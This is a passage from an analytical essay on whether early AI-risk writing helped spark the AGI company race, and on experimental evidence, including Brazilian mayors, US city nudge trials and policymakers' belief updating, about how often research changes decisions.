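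In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. These claims are specific, and Altman was in a position to know about the last one because he helped make that decision. But the remark didn't hurt Altman's interests, since it made one of the harshest critics of companies like OpenAI partly responsible for them.

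The remark still fits the earlier record, which includes meetings, investments and recommendations from before the companies were founded. None of the later plans has as much evidence behind it. Without the early writers, DeepMind might have had more trouble raising money, and OpenAI might not have existed in a similar form.

### Would there have been a race anyway?

Some people in AI safety think their own movement helped start the AI race. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes the movement had made. One of the most common answers was that it had supported the leading AGI companies, which led to the race. The experts weren't a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI took part. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* goes further, arguing that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of efforts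 to recruit people to work on existential risk, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good.

The warnings could have had this effect without recommending it. Their claim that a machine smarter than people was possible and would be enormously powerful could excite an entrepreneur as easily as frighten one. Anyone who also believed somebody was bound to build it had a reason to try to be first. Altman's email follows this reasoning closely.

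The usual reply is that companies would have raced to build AI for profit anyway. Google had started a deep learning project by 2011. In 2012, a neural network built by Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the following year Google bought their small company after an auction that included Baidu and Microsoft. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. These companies could see that better AI would be profitable without reading about superintelligence.

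Kidd makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers developed to make models do what people want. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers they prefer. The technique also made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Kidd thinks somebody else would soon have invented it, because the idea was already around. He also doubts that a delay of a year or two would have produced much extra safety research, since the field was so small. He is still "50-50" on whether the technique sped up AI unnecessarily.

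The reply is convincing about the existence of a race but much less so about its timing and aim. Google had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT but kept them from the public, and it hurried to release one after OpenAI did. Without OpenAI, the commercial race might have begun later, with different leaders and without AGI as its declared goal. The early warnings may therefore have given an existing contest between companies a more ambitious aim, as "Situational Awareness" may have done for the rivalry with China.

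Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also argues that if critics blame the movement for all three companies, they must credit it with its long public record of worrying about AI and trying to prevent a disaster, which people now draw on when deciding what to do. He thinks the benefits may outweigh the harm, but he finds the opposite plausible too. Asya agrees with much of his argument and expects that without the movement, people would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. Asya's employer funds the movement, so this assessment isn't neutral.

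Habryka's rule is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings did net harm, because nobody can say how many months the companies' founders cut from the time available or how much safer the movement made the remaining time. Both sides agree that a few writers with small audiences helped bring about some of the most powerful companies in the world. None of those writers intended this, and Yudkowsky has spent years trying to stop those companies.

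## How often research changes decisions in other fields

Any estimate of how OpenAI's founding would have gone without Yudkowsky's essays, or the drafting of California's law without the governor's experts, is partly guesswork, because neither event can be rerun. Economists have had more success with smaller decisions, such as whether a town reminds its residents to pay their taxes, because there are thousands of towns and researchers can choose at random which ones hear about the evidence.

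### Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a confederation of Brazilian municipalities that holds a training convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their experiment to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor explained that reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes in several randomised trials, and showed the mayors a sample letter. Each mayor also got a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns to ask whether they sent reminder letters.

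Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Comparing them with the mayors who stayed away would be misleading, because keen mayors might have sent letters anyway. Hjort and colleagues instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, and scaled up the result to allow for the low attendance:

effect of attending = (difference in use of reminders) / (difference in attendance)

By this estimate, attending raised the chance that a town used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points.

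An invitation alone had a much smaller effect, about 4 percentage points, or roughly 34 extra towns among the 881. This smaller effect may be the better comparison for a plan posted on a website, since its author can't make anyone read it.

The result also shows how easily a researcher could claim too much credit. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the control group, about 42 in every 100 later used reminders, and about 32 of those 42 would have done so anyway. The session was successful, but it caused only about a quarter of the cases in which a town used reminders after its mayor attended.

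Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that some mayors simply learned that such letters exist, or that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. They did check whether the session had just made mayors think more about tax. If it had, the towns might also have offered more financial incentives for paying on time, but the towns didn't.

### Cities that ran their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studies 30 US cities that had run their own trials, so they could not dismiss the evidence as coming from another country. The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team helped them carry out 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a "nudge", here a letter, email, text message or similar communication worded to encourage people to do something such as pay a fine or register a business. Some trials reworded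 a message that the city already sent, but most introduced a new one. City staff helped design the messages and settled any legal or political problems beforehand.

DellaVigna and colleagues later asked every department whether it had used the nudge after the trial. The cities had adopted it in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. They adopted 30% of the nudges that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had made no difference or had done harm. With so few trials, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

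Whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial predicted adoption much better. Cities adopted 14 of 21 nudges in existing messages, but only 6 of 52 in messages they had created for the trial. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. If a department sends a letter every year, somebody already has that job, and changing the wording takes little effort. After a trial of a new letter, the department has to decide to keep sending it, and somebody has to find the time. When cities didn't adopt a nudge in a new message, they stopped sending the message altogether.

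The published percentages imply that the gap was even wider among the nudges that clearly worked, with cities keeping nine of the ten in existing messages and only one of the 23 in new messages. Evidence did seem to matter when cities already had a routine for using it, since they kept only five of the 11 existing-message nudges that hadn't clearly worked.

The cities didn't decide at random which messages would be new, so something else could explain part of this gap. Cost is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the gap was about as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper letters. Better-run city governments are also unlikely to be the main explanation, because the gap also appeared between trials within the same city.

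DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of nudge units or governments, to predict the results. Their average guess for overall adoption, 32%, was accurate, but they expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 points, and it was 55. City officials who answered a later survey said they most needed decision-makers to make adoption a priority. They rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful of seven options.

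DellaVigna and colleagues also list adoption rates from other studies:

| What researchers or officials had tried | Who could adopt it | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Varying rental prices with the age of the car | 10 sites of a US car rental firm | 0% |
| A more efficient way to make footballs | 132 firms in Pakistan | 14% |
| Development projects with US aid funding | 41 organisations | 24% reached over a million people |
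| Nudges in city messages | Departments in 30 US cities | 27% |
| Standard management practices | 28 textile plants in India | 46% in use nine years later |
| 633 policies under trial in Chinese regions | Chinese central ministries and commissions | 54% became national |

These figures overstate the influence of research, because some adopters would have made the same change without it. The studies also count adoption differently, so the table gives only a rough range. It does show that people often don't use a tested idea even when nobody is campaigning against it.

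Existing routines also seem to matter in several of the AI cases. California's law mostly required what leading developers already did, though company opposition explains this at least as well as inertia does. METR's access to Anthropic grew through a series of joint exercises. An author who wants a developer to act would probably do better to improve a process the developer already runs than to propose a new one.

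### How officials revise their beliefs

Research can also fail earlier, if the people who hear about it don't believe it. In another experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved their guesses roughly 30% of the way to the study's result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. Officials were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36, by the researchers' estimate, to see a result.

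How far they should have moved depends on how certain they were and how precise the study was. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, set out the standard rule for combining the two:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, and a study finds that it raises enrolment by 4. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, k, the weight on the study's estimate, is 0.5 and the official's new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is four times that of the official's estimate, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.4.

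Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary programme. They then saw invented results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, including one result two points better or worse than they had expected, and gave their probabilities again.

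The participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to the confidence intervals. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies, and to give a 95% range that is 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about such programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the groups in how they handled new evidence.

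The bias towards good news is less well established, because Hjort and colleagues looked for it among Brazilian officials and didn't find it. Both teams found that people pay too little attention to a study's precision. In Brazil, one study had about 11 times as many participants as another, so officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their own beliefs. They gave it only 1.8 times as much.

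This neglect probably matters more for AI forecasts, which tend to be very uncertain. It may be one reason so many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm date. If the bias towards good news also applies to AI, warnings would have less influence than good news, but neither experiment asked people about a danger.

One experiment in DellaVigna and colleagues' list concerned AI. It tested AI education on 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan and measured their support for AI in policy. This is very different from asking officials to restrict a powerful industry, and DellaVigna and colleagues class the experiment among studies of mostly hypothetical decisions.

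### Influence that takes years

All these experiments test whether a particular finding leads to a particular decision. The sociologist Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, thought this was only part of its influence. Research can settle a decision, as when a city switches to a new letter after reading that it works better than the old one. Social scientists call this instrumental use. Research can also slowly change which problems officials notice, what they think causes them and which solutions seem reasonable. Weiss called this the enlightenment function of research, and others call it conceptual use.

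Conaway, who has spent her career trying to connect research and policy, quotes Weiss's 1977 observation that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use, in which officials apply research directly to a decision. The William T. Grant Foundation cites Weiss's later remark that some of research's contributions may "not be visible to the naked eye".

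This kind of influence is hard to see because there is often no single decision to examine. An idea may take twenty years to spread through textbooks, newspapers and conversations, and by then an official may regard it as common sense and not know where it came from. None of the four tests for influence works well here. The text appeared before the official adopted the idea, but so did hundreds of others, and people don't cite ideas that are already widely accepted.

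A control group doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a new idea about taxes spreads to every town in the country and raises the share that send tax reminders from 20% to 50%. Researchers who then invite half of the mayors to a talk about the idea might find no difference between the groups, because the uninvited mayors already know about it. They would conclude that the idea had no effect, although it had changed policy in 30% of the towns. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment misses such indirect influence, including through donors and citizens.

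The early books and essays about superintelligence are the best example in AI of writing that changed how people think. They gave company founders a goal and a fear years before anyone proposed a specific safeguard. The harm that critics of minimal plans describe would also come from changes in how people think, so we would learn little about whether the critics are right from an experiment in which no company copied such a plan.

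But invisible influence is also convenient to claim. An author whose proposals everyone ignored can say that they still changed the climate of opinion, and a critic can say that a plan did harm in the same invisible way. Either claim needs some evidence, such as people's accounts of how their views changed or a record of a phrase spreading over time.

### From reminder letters to slowing AI

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. A town that sends them can also expect to collect more money. A developer that slows down, by contrast, may lose customers, staff and its lead, and a government that makes it slow down has to overrule some of the richest companies in the world. A free lesson on the letters persuaded only about one extra mayor in ten, so an essay arguing for a slowdown should usually persuade a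 smaller share of decision-makers.

A mayor can also decide alone to send the letters, while a slowdown usually needs several rivals or governments to agree. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a measure required three mayors to act and each decided independently. The session would raise the chance that all three acted from about 3% to 7%, a gain of 4 points compared with 10 for a single mayor. Developers watch each other, so one company's decision could lead others to follow, as when Altman matched Amodei's promise on outside evaluators. One company's pause could also discourage rivals from pausing, if they saw it as a chance to get ahead.

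The mayors also had better evidence, since an organisation they trusted told them about several trials of the same letter. Nobody has run a trial of an international slowdown, and many officials regard the people who propose one as campaigners.

AI safety writers have some advantages. The mayors heard a single 45-minute talk, whereas researchers at places like Redwood argue with company staff for years and can adapt a proposal to the company's systems. Some of their proposals also cost little, such as better monitoring of AI agents that a company already monitors. For these proposals, the Brazilian and American results may be a fair guide to how often companies will act, or may even underestimate it.

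It would be hard to measure by experiment how much AI safety writing changes decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect like the one in Brazil, researchers would need about 360 decision-makers in each group, even if everyone they invited turned up, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. The United States has thousands of state legislators, so researchers could test whether a briefing on AI risk changes how they vote, but a vote for a transparency law would be much easier to win than a vote for a pause.
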